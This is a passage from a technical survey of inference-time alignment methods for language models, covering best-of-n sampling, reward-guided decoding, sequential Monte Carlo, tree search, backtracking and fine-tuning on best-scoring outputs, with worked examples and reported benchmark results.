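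*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) extends the analysis to imperfect scorers. It measures a scorer's error by how often the scorer ranks two base-model samples differently from the true reward. When this error is small, best-of-n with a well-chosen n achieves the best win rate that any method of sampling and scoring can guarantee. Huang and colleagues had earlier found best-of-n suboptimal, but they judged methods by mean true reward and scorers by squared error. The choice of n matters in both analyses because, with too many samples, the winner may be a response that the scorer overrates, as a later section explains.

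### Why each extra sample adds less

The nth sample is the best so far with probability 1/n, and even then it usually beats the previous best by only a little. *AdaBoN* (Raman, Asi and Kale, 2025) proves that, for any reward distribution with a finite mean, the average top score never falls as n grows, and each extra draw adds no more to it than the one before. Under the no-ties formula, raising n from 1 to 2 adds 16.7 points to the win rate, going from 8 to 16 adds 5.2, and going from 64 to 128 adds 0.8.

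The proof applies to single draws, but the gain from doubling n can still grow for a while. If one response in a thousand is correct, going from 50 to 100 samples raises the chance of getting at least one correct response from 4.9% to 9.5%.

Answers that the scorer rates higher may not seem much better to another judge. By the same symmetry argument as before, the best of 3,840 samples should outscore the best of 120 about 97% of the time according to the scorer that picked them. In *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024) used a reward model to select answers from three models, then had GPT-4-Turbo judge such pairs. The best of 3,840 won 76% of the time for Mistral-7B, 59% for Llama-3-8B and 53% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the last barely above chance despite 32 times the computation.

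### Gains measured in 2025 and 2026

The gains can be large on mathematics. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) tested six models on the MATH500 problems. Single samples were right 64.4% of the time on average. Best-of-n with the strongest scorer in the comparison was right 74.4% of the time, averaged over values of n from 8 to 128.

Gains on software tasks are usually smaller. *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026) drew 32 attempts at each issue in SWE-bench Verified and used another language model to choose one. This added 4.5 points for the paper's 32-billion-parameter model and up to 7.9 for smaller ones, but a perfect choice would have scored much higher. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) ran several agents in parallel and had the model choose among their results, which added 1.1, 2.4 and 1.9 points on three versions of SWE-bench. Selection did much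 better on a subset of BrowseComp, a set of hard web-research questions, where it recovered about 70% of the gap between a single attempt and a perfect choice among three.

How the scorer compares candidates can matter as much as how many there are. *V₁* (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash write eight fixes for each of the 300 issues in SWE-bench Lite and then judge them itself. Taking the first fix solved 26.3% of issues. Scoring each fix separately and choosing from those scores solved 28.3%, while comparing fixes in pairs solved 33.3%. The paired comparisons helped the model tell fixes that repaired the underlying fault from superficial ones. Subjective preferences are harder to judge. In *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of varied preferences, the strongest reward model picked the best of four responses only 49% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

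Best-of-n can also make results worse. *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (2026) drew five samples per question on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. In 87.5% of cases all five gave the same answer, so even a perfect selector would have added only three points. One language-model selector picked a correct answer on 5 of the 18 questions where the first sample was wrong and another was right, but it replaced a correct first answer with a wrong one 15 times. Checking how often the samples disagree is an easy way to predict this problem.

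### Choosing with a temperature

Soft best-of-n differs from ordinary best-of-n only in how it chooses among the n responses. It picks response i with probability proportional to exp(rᵢ/λ), where rᵢ is the response's score and λ is a temperature. As λ approaches zero, this becomes ordinary best-of-n. As λ grows very large, it becomes a uniformly random choice among the n samples, which has the same distribution as a single draw from the model.

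For values of λ in between, the output approaches the tilted distribution with β = λ as n grows. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that for rewards between 0 and 1, the KL divergence of the tilted distribution from the output is at most

sinh²(1/(2λ)) / n

where sinh is the hyperbolic sine. With λ = 0.25 and n = 100, the bound is 0.13 nats. With λ = 0.1, the same guarantee takes about 42,000 samples, because a sharper target depends more on rare, high-scoring responses.

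*Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) proves that the method's output is never further from the base model than the tilted distribution it approximates. In the four-response example, setting λ = 0.25 keeps the divergence below 0.64 nats for every n.

Like β, λ needs retuning whenever the scorer changes. The method sometimes doesn't select the highest-scoring response in the pool. It suits users who want to control the distance from the base model, but is a poor choice for someone with a reliable scorer who only wants the best answer.

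### Stopping weak responses early

A team that expects many requests can train a model to imitate the selected responses, as a later section describes, instead of generating n responses each time. Stopping unpromising responses early also reduces computation.

Speculative rejection, the method of Sun, Haider and colleagues, takes advantage of the fact that short texts need little GPU memory. It runs as follows:

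1. Start as many responses as the GPU can hold while they are still short.
2. When memory is nearly full, score all the partial responses with the reward model.
3. Stop a fixed fraction of them, such as the lower-scoring half, and continue the rest.
4. Repeat until every remaining response is finished, and return the one with the highest score.

Stopping low-scoring responses early works only if a response that scores well early tends to score well at the end. In one example with 1,000 responses, stopping every response that scored lower at 256 tokens than the eventual winner did at that point would have saved about 85% of the tokens. The winner isn't known that early, so the actual method stops a fixed fraction of the responses, choosing those with the lowest scores.

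Speculative rejection on one GPU reached average scores that ordinary best-of-n would have needed 16 to 32 GPUs to match. Averaged over the three models, GPT-4-Turbo rated speculative rejection's responses above the best of 120 in 66% of comparisons, and rated the best of 3,840 above the best of 120 in 63%. Part of the reduction in GPUs may come from software, since best-of-n ran on a standard generation library and speculative rejection on a purpose-built system. The benefit was smaller for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose short answers left fewer chances for rejection.

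Reward models normally learn from complete responses, so their scores for partial ones are less reliable. Choosing early also discards responses that start badly but would have recovered. The next section covers methods that also choose between partial responses but then generate new continuations from the ones they keep.

### Setting n for each prompt

Easy prompts need fewer samples than hard ones. One approach is to draw responses one at a time and stop when the best is good enough. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, take the rule from a classic problem in economics in which someone pays to open boxes with unknown prizes. If a draw costs c, the threshold τ is the value at which one more draw would gain exactly c on average:

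average of max(r − τ, 0) = c

The best policy is to stop once the top reward reaches τ.

If the reward is u, the share of base-model samples that a response beats, the equation becomes (1 − τ)²/2 = c. With c = 0.001, the threshold τ is 0.955 and the average number of draws is 22. More generally, Beirami and colleagues show that if a sample passes the threshold with probability w, this kind of sampling takes 1/w draws on average, has a win rate of 1 − w/2 and produces an output distribution log(1/w) nats from the base model. Matching the 97.6% win rate of best-of-40 takes an average of 20.5 draws instead of 40, but the output distribution is 3.02 nats from the base model instead of 2.71.

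In practice nobody knows the reward distribution in advance, so the threshold has to be estimated from the samples drawn so far. Kalayci and colleagues fit a curve to the scores above the median and set the threshold cautiously high while the estimate is uncertain. In simulations with four language models, two reward models and 200 prompts, their method matched the quality of a fixed n with 15% to 35% fewer samples. The reduction was larger for higher quality targets.

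Drawing one response at a time is slow, however, because a server can generate many in parallel. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, allow at most two batches. After the first, they compute how much N more draws would raise the best u on average:

N/(N + 1) − u + u^(N+1)/(N + 1)

If the best response so far beats half of the base model's samples, four more draws raise that fraction by 0.31 on average. If it beats 90% of them, the average increase is only 0.02. The method draws a second batch if the expected gain is worth the extra computation and waiting time, and it predicts how long the second batch will take from the time the first one took.

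In simulations, two batches matched the quality of best-of-40 with 25% fewer samples when the method was given the exact value of u, but only 10% fewer when it had to estimate u from the scores. The simulations also measured a total that combined samples and delay. When a second of delay counted as much as ten samples and larger batches took no longer than small ones, two batches reduced this total by 0.5%. When delay grew in proportion to batch size and each second counted ten times as much, the reduction was 28%. These figures assume that the first batch's speed predicts the second's perfectly, and nobody has yet tested the method on a live server.

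A team with many prompts to process can instead move samples from easy prompts to hard ones. Suppose one prompt has a 95% chance of success per sample, another has a 5% chance, and the budget is 50 samples. An even split solves 1.72 prompts on average. Drawing ten samples for each and giving the other 30 to whichever prompt is still unsolved raises this to 1.87. AdaBoN applies this idea to graded rewards. It estimates each prompt's reward distribution from a first round of samples, then assigns the rest one by one to the prompt with the largest expected gain. Across 12 pairings of a language model with a reward model, it was competitive with even splits of budgets 20% larger. With a single prompt there is nothing to reallocate, and Jacobson and colleagues point out that AdaBoN then takes twice as long as ordinary best-of-n for the same number of samples.

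A model's own predictions can also guide the choice of n. The pass@k formula gives the number of samples needed for a likely success if the estimated success rate is realistic. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026) found that one process reward model's raw scores were too tightly bunched to give useful guidance until they were recalibrated. In *Zero-Overhead Introspection for Adaptive Test-Time Compute* (2025), the model updates its predictions during generation, stops weak or overlong responses, and draws more samples where the predicted rewards vary widely. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, the method raised accuracy by up to 12 points over majority voting and score-weighted selection, while using less compute on average.

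## Steering the answer while it is being written

Guided decoding adjusts the model's next-token probabilities at each step, making tokens that tend to lead to high rewards more likely and the others less likely. By contrast, best-of-n scores only complete responses, and speculative rejection only decides which partial responses to finish. Guided decoding leaves the network's weights unchanged, but it needs access to the next-token probabilities and an estimate of the reward each partial response will lead to.

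### The exact rule for the next token

The tilted distribution from the first section, t(y) = p(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z, assigns probabilities to complete responses. To sample from it one token at a time, we need the probability it gives to each possible next token. Write s for the part of the response written so far, and p(s) for the probability that a response from the base model starts with s. Adding up t(y) over every response that starts with s gives

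t(s) = p(s) × (average of exp(r/β) over the base model's completions of s) / Z

The prefix value V(s) expresses that average on the same scale as the rewards:

V(s) = β log( average of exp(r/β) over the base model's completions of s )

This turns the first equation into t(s) = p(s) exp(V(s)/β)/Z. If sz is s followed by the token z, the probability of z after s is t(sz)/t(s), and Z cancels:

t(z | s) = p(z | s) × exp(V(sz)/β) / exp(V(s)/β)

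The denominator is the same for every candidate token, so the rule is to multiply each token's base probability by exp(V/β) and renormalise. Over a whole response, the intermediate values cancel and the product of the token probabilities is exactly t(y).

Another exact way to sample from t is to draw complete responses and accept each with a probability proportional to exp(r/β). *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) compares this with applying the same test to single tokens. Suppose the target makes the right token twice as likely as the base model does at each of 20 steps. Testing complete responses can then take about a million draws (2^20), while testing single tokens with exact prefix values takes about two tries per step.

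For example, suppose β is 0.25 and the next token is either X, with probability 0.9, or Y, with probability 0.1. After X the reward r is always 0.5. After Y it is 1 or 0 with equal chance. The average of exp(r/β) is 7.39 for X and (54.6 + 1)/2 = 27.8 for Y. Multiplying by the base probabilities gives 6.65 and 2.78, so exact guidance raises the probability of Y from 0.1 to 2.78/9.43, or 0.29.

Many methods use the mean reward of the completions instead, which is 0.5 for both tokens and leaves Y at 0.10. Others use the highest reward that any completion can reach.

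| Value used | V after X | V after Y | Probability of Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Exact value at β = 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.29 |
| Highest reachable reward | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.45 |

The exact value always lies between the mean and the maximum. It approaches the mean when β is large and the maximum when β is close to zero.

*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2024) proves that guidance by mean reward is the best rule for a narrower problem, in which the method may change only the next token and the base model writes the rest. In practice, the method changes the later tokens too. In the example, after Y, mean-reward guidance chooses the good ending 98% of the time, but it reaches Y only one time in ten. Its average reward is 0.55, compared with 0.64 for exact guidance.

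### Where prefix values come from

Nobody can average over every completion of a real model, so each method approximates the average. *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021), an early example, trained a classifier to predict from a partial text whether the finished text would have some attribute, such as a formal style. It multiplies the probability of each possible next token by the classifier's prediction for the text with that token added, then samples a token in proportion to the results. If the predictions are right, Bayes' rule implies that this samples from the base distribution restricted to texts with the attribute. The method improved results on completing couplets, controlling the topic of a text and making translations more formal.

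Controlled Decoding, the method of Mudgal and colleagues, extends this to graded rewards. The base model writes complete responses, a reward model scores them, and a second network learns to predict the final score from every prefix. The training minimises squared error, so the predictions approach the mean reward. A variant called CD-Q uses Bellman backups, which a later section explains, and can learn from responses that another model wrote. Predicting the score from a prefix is hard for both versions. On 1,500 pairs of test responses from a human preference dataset, the reward model matched human preferences 70.9% of the time, and the two prefix scorers matched them 62.9% and 63.1% of the time.

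*ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) skips the extra training. It takes the k most likely next tokens, appends each one to the text and scores the result with an ordinary reward model. It adds this score, multiplied by a weight w, to the language model's own score for the token, then picks the token with the highest total. With k = 10 and w = 1.5, a fine-tuned LLaMA-7B got an average reward 19.6% higher than it did by always taking its most likely token. However, the same reward model guided the responses and scored them. GPT-4 rated the guided responses better or tied in 64% of comparisons. Raising w too far lowered even the reward model's own score.

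*Transfer Q* (Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) estimates the value of each candidate token by having a model already trained on human preferences write the rest of the response, then scoring the complete text. This gives the reward model the kind of input it was trained on, but it takes a lot of computation. With ten candidates per step, a 100-token response requires about 50,000 tokens of trial completions. On 300 prompts in each of three setups, GPT-4 rated the results at least as good as those of the preference-trained model alone in 70% to 77% of comparisons. The method also draws its candidate tokens from the preference-trained model and reweights them, so its distance from the original base model reflects both the training and the reweighting.

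An autoregressive reward model has the same form as a language model and gives a probability π(z | s) to every next token. Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, define the reward of a response as the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. They train it on pairs of complete responses with the usual loss, and generate from

p(z | s) × π(z | s)^(1/β)

renormalised at each step. Each token takes one pass through the base model and one through the reward model, however many candidates there are.

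Xu and colleagues prove that any reward can take this form, up to a constant for each prompt, which doesn't affect the target. The result applies to complete responses, and renormalising at every token is still an approximation. If such a model fitted exp(r/β) perfectly in the example with X and Y, its probability for Y would be proportional to the sum of exp(r/β) over Y's two endings, whereas the exact rule uses the average. Combining this model with the base model would give Y a probability of 0.46 instead of 0.29.

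Separate autoregressive reward models, such as one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, can guide the same response, and users can change the weight on each without retraining. Later work, including *UniARM* (2026), combines several objectives in a single reward model.

### Reward models that have only seen complete responses

ARGS uses a reward model to score partial responses, which it was not trained on. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, prove that this is not guaranteed to work. The pairwise training loss involves only the scores of complete responses, so a model can minimise it perfectly and still give partial responses arbitrary scores. For instance, it could score every partial response as 0 and give the correct reward only when the response ends, in which case guidance would change nothing until the last token.

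Real networks generalise, and their scores for partial texts are usually better than arbitrary, as the gains from ARGS suggest. But using these scores can also make the output worse. In an English-to-German translation test, ARGS lowered BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, from 31.7 to 29.4, although the standard errors were about 3.5 points.

Their fix, PARGS, trains the reward model on prefixes as well as full responses. For each length i, the model is trained to score the first i tokens of the response people preferred above the first i tokens of the other. With unlimited data, the difference between two prefix scores then reflects how often people prefer responses that start with the first prefix to responses that start with the second.

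On summarising Reddit posts with GPT2-large, PARGS reached an average reward of 2.36, as graded by a separate reward model, compared with 1.57 for ARGS and 2.20 for best-of-10. On two dialogue datasets with 7-billion-parameter models, best-of-10 clearly beat PARGS, scoring 0.17 against −0.88 on one and 1.15 against 0.21 on the other. But by the paper's estimate, best-of-10 added 900% to the computation of one of the 7-billion-parameter models, while guidance added 47%. These results, like the others from 2021 to 2024, are now mainly of historical interest because the models were much weaker than current ones.

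Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out a weakness of PARGS in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*. A prefix that leads to the best response may also begin several bad ones, and if the bad ones are more common in the preference data, the prefix gets a low score. Mean-reward values can have a similar effect. Suppose one prefix leads to a reward of 6 or −6 with equal chance, and another always leads to 4. The means are 0 and 4, so the prefix that could lead to the best response scores lower. Whether this is an error depends on the goal. The exact value favours the risky prefix when β is below about 3 and the safe one above that.

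The 2025 paper proposes FaRMA, which scores each prefix by the highest reward it can lead to. Training alternates between the usual loss on pairs of complete responses and a loss that pulls the value of each prefix towards the highest value among its one-token extensions. FaRMA's network outputs values for the whole vocabulary at once, so it runs once per generated token instead of once per candidate token. The table shows the results for 100 Reddit summaries by Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, graded by a separate reward model. CARDS, an earlier method, generates a segment at a time and rejects segments that score too low. DPO and PPO are training methods that change the model's weights.

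| Method | Average reward | Model calls per response | Total time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.98 | – | 2 |
| Controlled Decoding | 1.15 | 663 | 29 |
| ARGS | 1.46 | 657 | 32 |
| PARGS | 1.56 | 642 | 31 |
| CARDS | 1.73 | 338 | 17 |
| FaRMA | 2.05 | 107 | 5 |
| DPO | 2.08 | – | 2 |
| PPO | 2.05 | – | 2 |

The standard errors are 0.14 to 0.19, so FaRMA's lead over PARGS is fairly clear, but its differences from the trained models are not. On 50 dialogue prompts, FaRMA scored 1.80 and CARDS scored 1.92, a difference within the error, but CARDS took four times as long. The trained models generate as fast as the base model, but they have to be trained first.

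If a prefix's value is the highest reward reachable from it, a prefix with a one-in-a-million chance of an excellent ending gets the same value as one that is certain to reach that ending. Scoring prefixes this way works only if the later steps can find the good ending.

### Small models as guides

Training a reward model the size of the base model may cost more than a team can afford, so several methods use a smaller one. One way needs no reward model at all, only two versions of a small language model, before and after training on human preferences. If training reached the tilted distribution, the formula for that distribution can be solved for the reward:

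r(y) = β log( p_after(y) / p_before(y) ) + a constant for the prompt

The ratio of the two models' probabilities for each token therefore measures how far training pushed that token up or down. Applying the same push to a large model gives

q(z | s) ∝ p_large(z | s) × p_after(z | s) / p_before(z | s)

For example, suppose the large model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and training moved the small model's probabilities from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.2 and 0.8. The ratios of the small model's new probabilities to its old ones are 0.4 and 1.6. Multiplying the large model's probabilities by these ratios gives 0.24 and 0.64, which become 0.27 and 0.73 after renormalising. The guided model therefore gives the second token the higher probability, though not as high as the small trained model does. Raising the ratios to a power above 1 strengthens the effect of the small model's training,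 and a power between 0 and 1 weakens it.

If the large model were the same as the small untrained one, the formula would reproduce the small trained model exactly. With a different large model it is an approximation, because the two models would finish the same prefix in different ways. The method also runs three models at every step, and they need the same vocabulary. GenARM needs only two models. Xu and colleagues used it to guide a 70-billion-parameter base model with a 7-billion-parameter reward model.

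### Intervening at only some tokens

The preceding text nearly determines most tokens in a response, so guiding them uses computation but changes little. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, apply guidance only where the base model is uncertain. At each step, they compute the entropy of the next-token distribution. If it is above a threshold, they reweight the most likely tokens by exp(βV), where V is the value and their β corresponds to 1/β in this report. Otherwise, the base model generates the token without guidance.

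Steering between 20% and 80% of tokens gave the best results. Steering every token was often worse than steering some, especially when the steering was strong. Choosing tokens by entropy worked better than choosing them at random, by position or by attention patterns. The best entropy threshold was about 1.0 across models and tasks, but models were more uncertain on harmful requests, so the same threshold led to more interventions on them. An error in the value estimate has little effect where the base model is nearly certain, but many such errors could add up over a long response. Hu and colleagues also warn that an entropy threshold misses tokens that the model is sure about but that matter a great deal.

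Steering about 20% of tokens matched best-of-8 with roughly a quarter of the computation. Steering each response in best-of-n reached the same quality as ordinary best-of-n with a third to a sixth as many passes through the language model. Steering 20% to 40% of tokens brought Qwen3 models that had only been pretrained level with the official chat versions on most benchmarks. Pretrained Llama 3 models caught up with their chat versions on safety but not on helpfulness or honesty, partly because their text was less fluent.

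The same study steered every token and compared different sources of values, using 100 prompts per benchmark. On a helpfulness benchmark, Qwen3-1.7B scored 1.81 without guidance, −9.57 with ARGS, −2.94 with Transfer Q and 5.53 with the paper's own value model. The comparison favours the paper's model, which learned from the scores of an 8-billion-parameter reward model, while ARGS and Transfer Q used a 1.7-billion-parameter one. Still, the two older methods made the responses worse than no guidance.

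Another approach brings in a stronger language model at a few points. *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) replaces the base model's token with a reasoning model's where the two disagree strongly. Replacing about 4% of tokens this way did better than replacing a random 25% or the first 25%. With a pair of 8-billion-parameter Llama models, replacing about 20% of tokens closed 91% of the gap in pass@8. Because the new tokens come from the stronger model, the gains don't measure what the base model could have written alone.

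*Trajectory-Triggered Sparse Collaborative Decoding* (2026) changed tokens at different positions and checked whether the final output changed. Early changes had the most effect, but there is little evidence early on that a response is going wrong. By the time the evidence is strong, the outcome is harder to change. The paper's system predicts failure from the pattern of the model's confidence so far and calls a stronger model when the predicted risk passes a threshold.

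### Blockwise best-of-K

Token-level guidance follows a single partial response and can't compare it with alternatives. Blockwise best-of-K, which Mudgal and colleagues introduced along with Controlled Decoding, draws K continuations of M tokens each, keeps the one with the highest prefix value and repeats from there. When M is the length of the whole response, this is ordinary best-of-n. Unlike token-level guidance, it needs only samples from the base model, not its probabilities.

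The selections add up quickly. If a response has L tokens, the KL divergence from the base model is at most

(L/M) × [ log K − (K − 1)/K ]

With K = 6, each block adds at most 0.96 nats of divergence, so the bound for three blocks is about the same as the 2.93 nats for best-of-50. In an experiment that rewarded long responses, K = 6 reached about the same length and divergence as best-of-50 with roughly an eighth as many generated tokens. The divergences in that comparison are upper bounds. Length is also unusually easy to predict from a partial response, so other rewards may give smaller savings. A user can start reading after the first block, because the method never revises a block it has accepted.

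If the values are mean rewards, the method's main weakness is that it may discard a block that leads to an excellent ending half the time in favour of one that leads to a fairly good ending every time.

### Sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo keeps N partial responses, called particles, and shifts effort towards the promising ones without committing to a single winner:

1. Propose. Extend every particle by one token or one block, sampling from the base model.
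2. Weight. Give each particle the weight exp( (V_new − V_old)/β ), where V_old and V_new are its prefix values before and after the extension.
3. Resample. Draw N particles from the current ones, with replacement and with probability proportional to weight. Strong particles get copied and weak ones disappear.
4. Repeat until every response is complete, using the actual score as the value of a complete response. Then return one of them, chosen at random after the last resampling.

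If the proposals come from something other than the base model, such as a guided version of it, each weight is also multiplied by the base model's probability for the extension divided by the proposal distribution's probability for it.

Multiplying the weights along a response cancels the intermediate values and leaves exp( (r − V₀)/β ), where V₀ is the value before the first token. With enough particles, the output therefore approaches the tilted distribution even if the intermediate values are wrong, but accurate values reduce the number of particles needed.

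In the example with X and Y, about 900 of 1,000 particles start with X and 100 with Y. The first resampling changes this to about 705 and 295 if it uses exact values. If it uses mean-reward values, the split stays at 900 and 100 until weighting by the final scores corrects it. The final proportions are the same either way. But with four particles, there is a 66% chance that none starts with Y, and later weighting cannot bring Y back.

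Resampling also reduces diversity, because each round removes some particles for good and the survivors descend from fewer and fewer of the original ones. With 64 equally weighted particles, one round of independent draws removes more than a third of them on average, and after an average of about 126 rounds, all of them descend from a single ancestor. Unequal weights make this happen sooner. A method that resamples at every token of a 1,000-token response may therefore end with 64 responses that share their first several hundred tokens.

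The usual remedy is to resample only when the weights become too uneven. The effective sample size measures how even they are, and equals the square of their sum divided by the sum of their squares. Four particles with weights of 8, 1, 1 and 1 have an effective sample size of 121/67, or about 1.8. A common rule is to resample when the effective sample size falls below half the number of particles, and to carry the weights forward otherwise. Resampling after whole blocks instead of single tokens also helps.

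### Tree search

The partial responses a model could write form a tree, with the empty response at the root and one branch for each possible next token or block. At each depth, beam search generates several continuations of each partial response it has kept, then keeps the K with the highest values. With K = 4 and four continuations each, it generates and scores 16 blocks to advance by one block.

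Monte Carlo tree search can also return to branches it left earlier. In each round, it follows the tree down to a promising partial response, adds a continuation, estimates its value, and uses the estimate to update every node on the path. It chooses branches by their average value so far plus a bonus for those with few visits. The bonus lets the search recover when an early estimate was too low. But the search has to store the tree, and it is harder to run in parallel than best-of-n because later rounds depend on the results of earlier ones.

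Both kinds of search look for high values, whereas sequential Monte Carlo tries to sample from a target distribution. The difference matters even with perfect values. Rohatgi and colleagues show that beam search does not in general sample from the tilted distribution, and give an example where methods designed to maximise reward obtain less of it than methods designed to sample. A search that always keeps the safest-looking branches can discard the ones that lead to the best endings. But a team with a reliable test of correctness may only want one passing answer, in which case it doesn't matter whether passing answers appear in the right proportions.

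Hu and colleagues compared their selective steering with chunk-based search, which looks for good continuations one block at a time. Steering 20% to 40% of tokens matched chunk-based search with a budget of eight candidates, while using a quarter to half of the computation.

### How value errors grow with length

Small errors in the value estimates can become large errors in the output. Rohatgi and colleagues show this with a base model that writes the letters a, b and c with equal probability. A response is acceptable if it contains no c, so the target is a random string of a's and b's. Suppose the value estimate is 10% too high whenever the latest letter is an a, and exact otherwise. Token-level guidance then chooses a with probability 1.1/2.1, or 52.4%, instead of 50%.

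In a string of 100 letters this adds about two a's, which is hard to notice. In a string of 10,000 it adds 238, nearly five standard deviations, and the guided distribution hardly overlaps with the target. Even at length 100, the string of all a's is about 105 times too likely. No value is wrong by more than 10%, but the effect grows with length because the guidance repeats the same error at every step.

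In the other example, the value estimate is always one token late. It gives every candidate for the next token the same value, so guidance leaves the base model's output unchanged. The estimate does show whether the previous token was a good one, but a method that can't go back and change that token can't use this information.

### Backtracking

Rohatgi and colleagues propose an algorithm, VGB, that can delete tokens as well as add them. Write W(s) for exp(V(s)/β). Starting from an empty response, the algorithm repeats the following steps:

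1. With probability 1/2, leave the text as it is. The proof needs this pause.
2. Otherwise, give weight W(s) to deleting the last token, and weight p(z | s) × W(sz) to adding each possible token z.
3. Choose one of these moves with probability proportional to its weight.

The algorithm can't delete from an empty response or add to a complete one. After a set number of steps, it returns the text if it is complete and starts again if it isn't.

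With exact values, the weights for adding a token sum to W(s), so the algorithm goes forwards and backwards equally often. If a prefix was valued too highly relative to its continuations, the algorithm becomes more likely to go back. In the example with a 10% error, moves made before the end of the string are deletions 51.2% of the time after an a and 48.8% after a b, and the extra deletions after an a undo the bias towards a.

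This correction is exact in the long run. The algorithm moves from s to sz at a rate proportional to p(s) × p(z | s) × W(sz), and from sz back to s at a rate proportional to p(sz) × W(sz). These rates are equal because p(sz) = p(s) × p(z | s), and this balance determines how often the algorithm visits each text. It visits a complete response y with frequency proportional to p(y) exp(r(y)/β), as in the tilted distribution. The values of partial responses don't affect this frequency, provided the final step uses the actual score rather than an estimate.

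Errors in the estimated values still slow the process. If every estimate of W is within a factor of 1 + ε of the truth, the number of steps grows roughly as H² × (1 + ε)⁴, where H is the number of tokens or blocks in a response. A run may also end on an incomplete text, and repeating it until it succeeds raises the total to about H³. A known modification brings this back to H². Ordinary generation takes H steps, so a 1,000-token response takes about a thousand times as many steps with this method, ignoring constant factors. Treating blocks of 50 tokens as single moves reduces H to 20, which is much more practical, though each move takes more work.

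The guarantee weakens when the values are accurate only on average. VGB still gives most of the target's typical responses a reasonable probability, but it may not match the target distribution. The bound on the number of steps also rises, growing with the fifth power of H.

The experiments so far are small. In one, Qwen-2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for a Python function, and both VGB and token-level guidance used the true score at the end. Over 20 repetitions with 1,000 correct outputs each, VGB's error in the distribution of test lengths was 69.8, compared with 92.2 for token-level guidance. The two methods were about equal on the types of object in the tests and the number of distinct tests. In another experiment, a small model trained on strings of balanced brackets completed an unusual opening. With equal numbers of base-model queries, no blockwise method beat VGB on both accuracy and variety.

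Backtracking can help even without a trained value model. Rohatgi and colleagues asked for English sentences of 32 tokens without the letter "e". The standard method bans every token that contains an "e", which can leave the model with a phrase it can't continue naturally. VGB could back out of such phrases, and GPT-4o-mini rated its sentences more coherent. Most of these gains took extra computation. The experiments also stopped as soon as a response was complete, which saves time but isn't covered by the theory.

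*Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) shows that VGB is a special case of a broader class of algorithms that can rewind a random process to an earlier state. *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026) adapts VGB to models that generate continuous data by removing noise step by step. Its experiments varied the error in the intermediate values while keeping the final score exact. The backtracking method stayed about equally accurate at every error level but needed more steps as the error grew. Direct guidance and sequential Monte Carlo with a limited number of particles both gave distorted results when the error was large.

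## Fine-tuning the model on its best-scoring outputs

Best-of-n and guided decoding require extra computation for every request. Fine-tuning moves that computation into training by changing the model's weights so that a single sample resembles a high-scoring one. A model that imitated best-of-16 perfectly would give answers of the same quality while generating only a sixteenth as much text. Whether this saves computation overall depends mainly on how many requests the model will serve.

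### Keeping the good responses

The simplest procedure has three steps:

1. Draw n responses to each training prompt from the base model.
2. Score them, and keep those above a threshold or those that a checker marks correct.
3. Train the model to make the kept responses more probable, by minimising the sum of −log q(y) over them, where q is the model in training.

Researchers call this method rejection-sampling fine-tuning, filtered fine-tuning or RAFT. With unlimited data and a network that can fit it, the result is the base distribution restricted to accepted responses. In the four-response example from the first section, a threshold of 0.5 keeps B and C, whose probabilities become 0.67 and 0.33. The mean reward is 0.633 at a KL divergence of 0.80 nats. The tilted distribution with β = 0.25 has a higher mean reward (0.706) and a lower KL divergence (0.64 nats), because it favours C over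 B, while the filter scales both probabilities by the same factor.

Filtering also shifts the training data toward easy prompts, since they produce more acceptable responses. In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) sampled 192 responses to each of 100 counting puzzles, 34 of them hard. Only 595 of the 7,961 correct responses came from the hard puzzles. Limiting the number of responses kept per prompt might help, but Chaudhry did not test this. The loss must also cover the token that ends a response. Chaudhry's first runs left that token out of the loss, and the share of responses that hit the length limit rose to 36%.

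*Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes this method as standard for training agents. It can also be used between two stages of reinforcement learning. For *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a model that had been through one stage generated four responses per query. The team filtered these to about a million examples and used them to retrain an earlier, clean checkpoint.

Sometimes fine-tuning a model on its best-scoring outputs doesn't improve its score. *Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation* (2026), a study of ranking recommendations, sampled eight responses per prompt and got an acceptable one for only 32% of prompts. The test score was 0.223 after training on those acceptable responses, compared with 0.225 before.

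### Weighting responses by their scores

A filter ignores how good each accepted response is. The alternative is to keep every response and weight it by exp(A/β), where the advantage A is the response's reward minus the average reward for that prompt. The loss becomes

−Σ exp(A(y)/β) log q(y)

The responses come from the base model, so on average each one's weight in the loss is proportional to p(y) exp(A(y)/β). The tilted distribution has these same proportions, so it minimises the loss. Subtracting the prompt's average reward does not change this target, but it stops prompts with generally high rewards from dominating training.

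The weakness is that a few responses can receive most of the total weight. In the four-response example, 100 samples have an effective sample size of about 36 at β = 0.25 and 16 at β = 0.1. Capping the weights makes them more even but changes the target.

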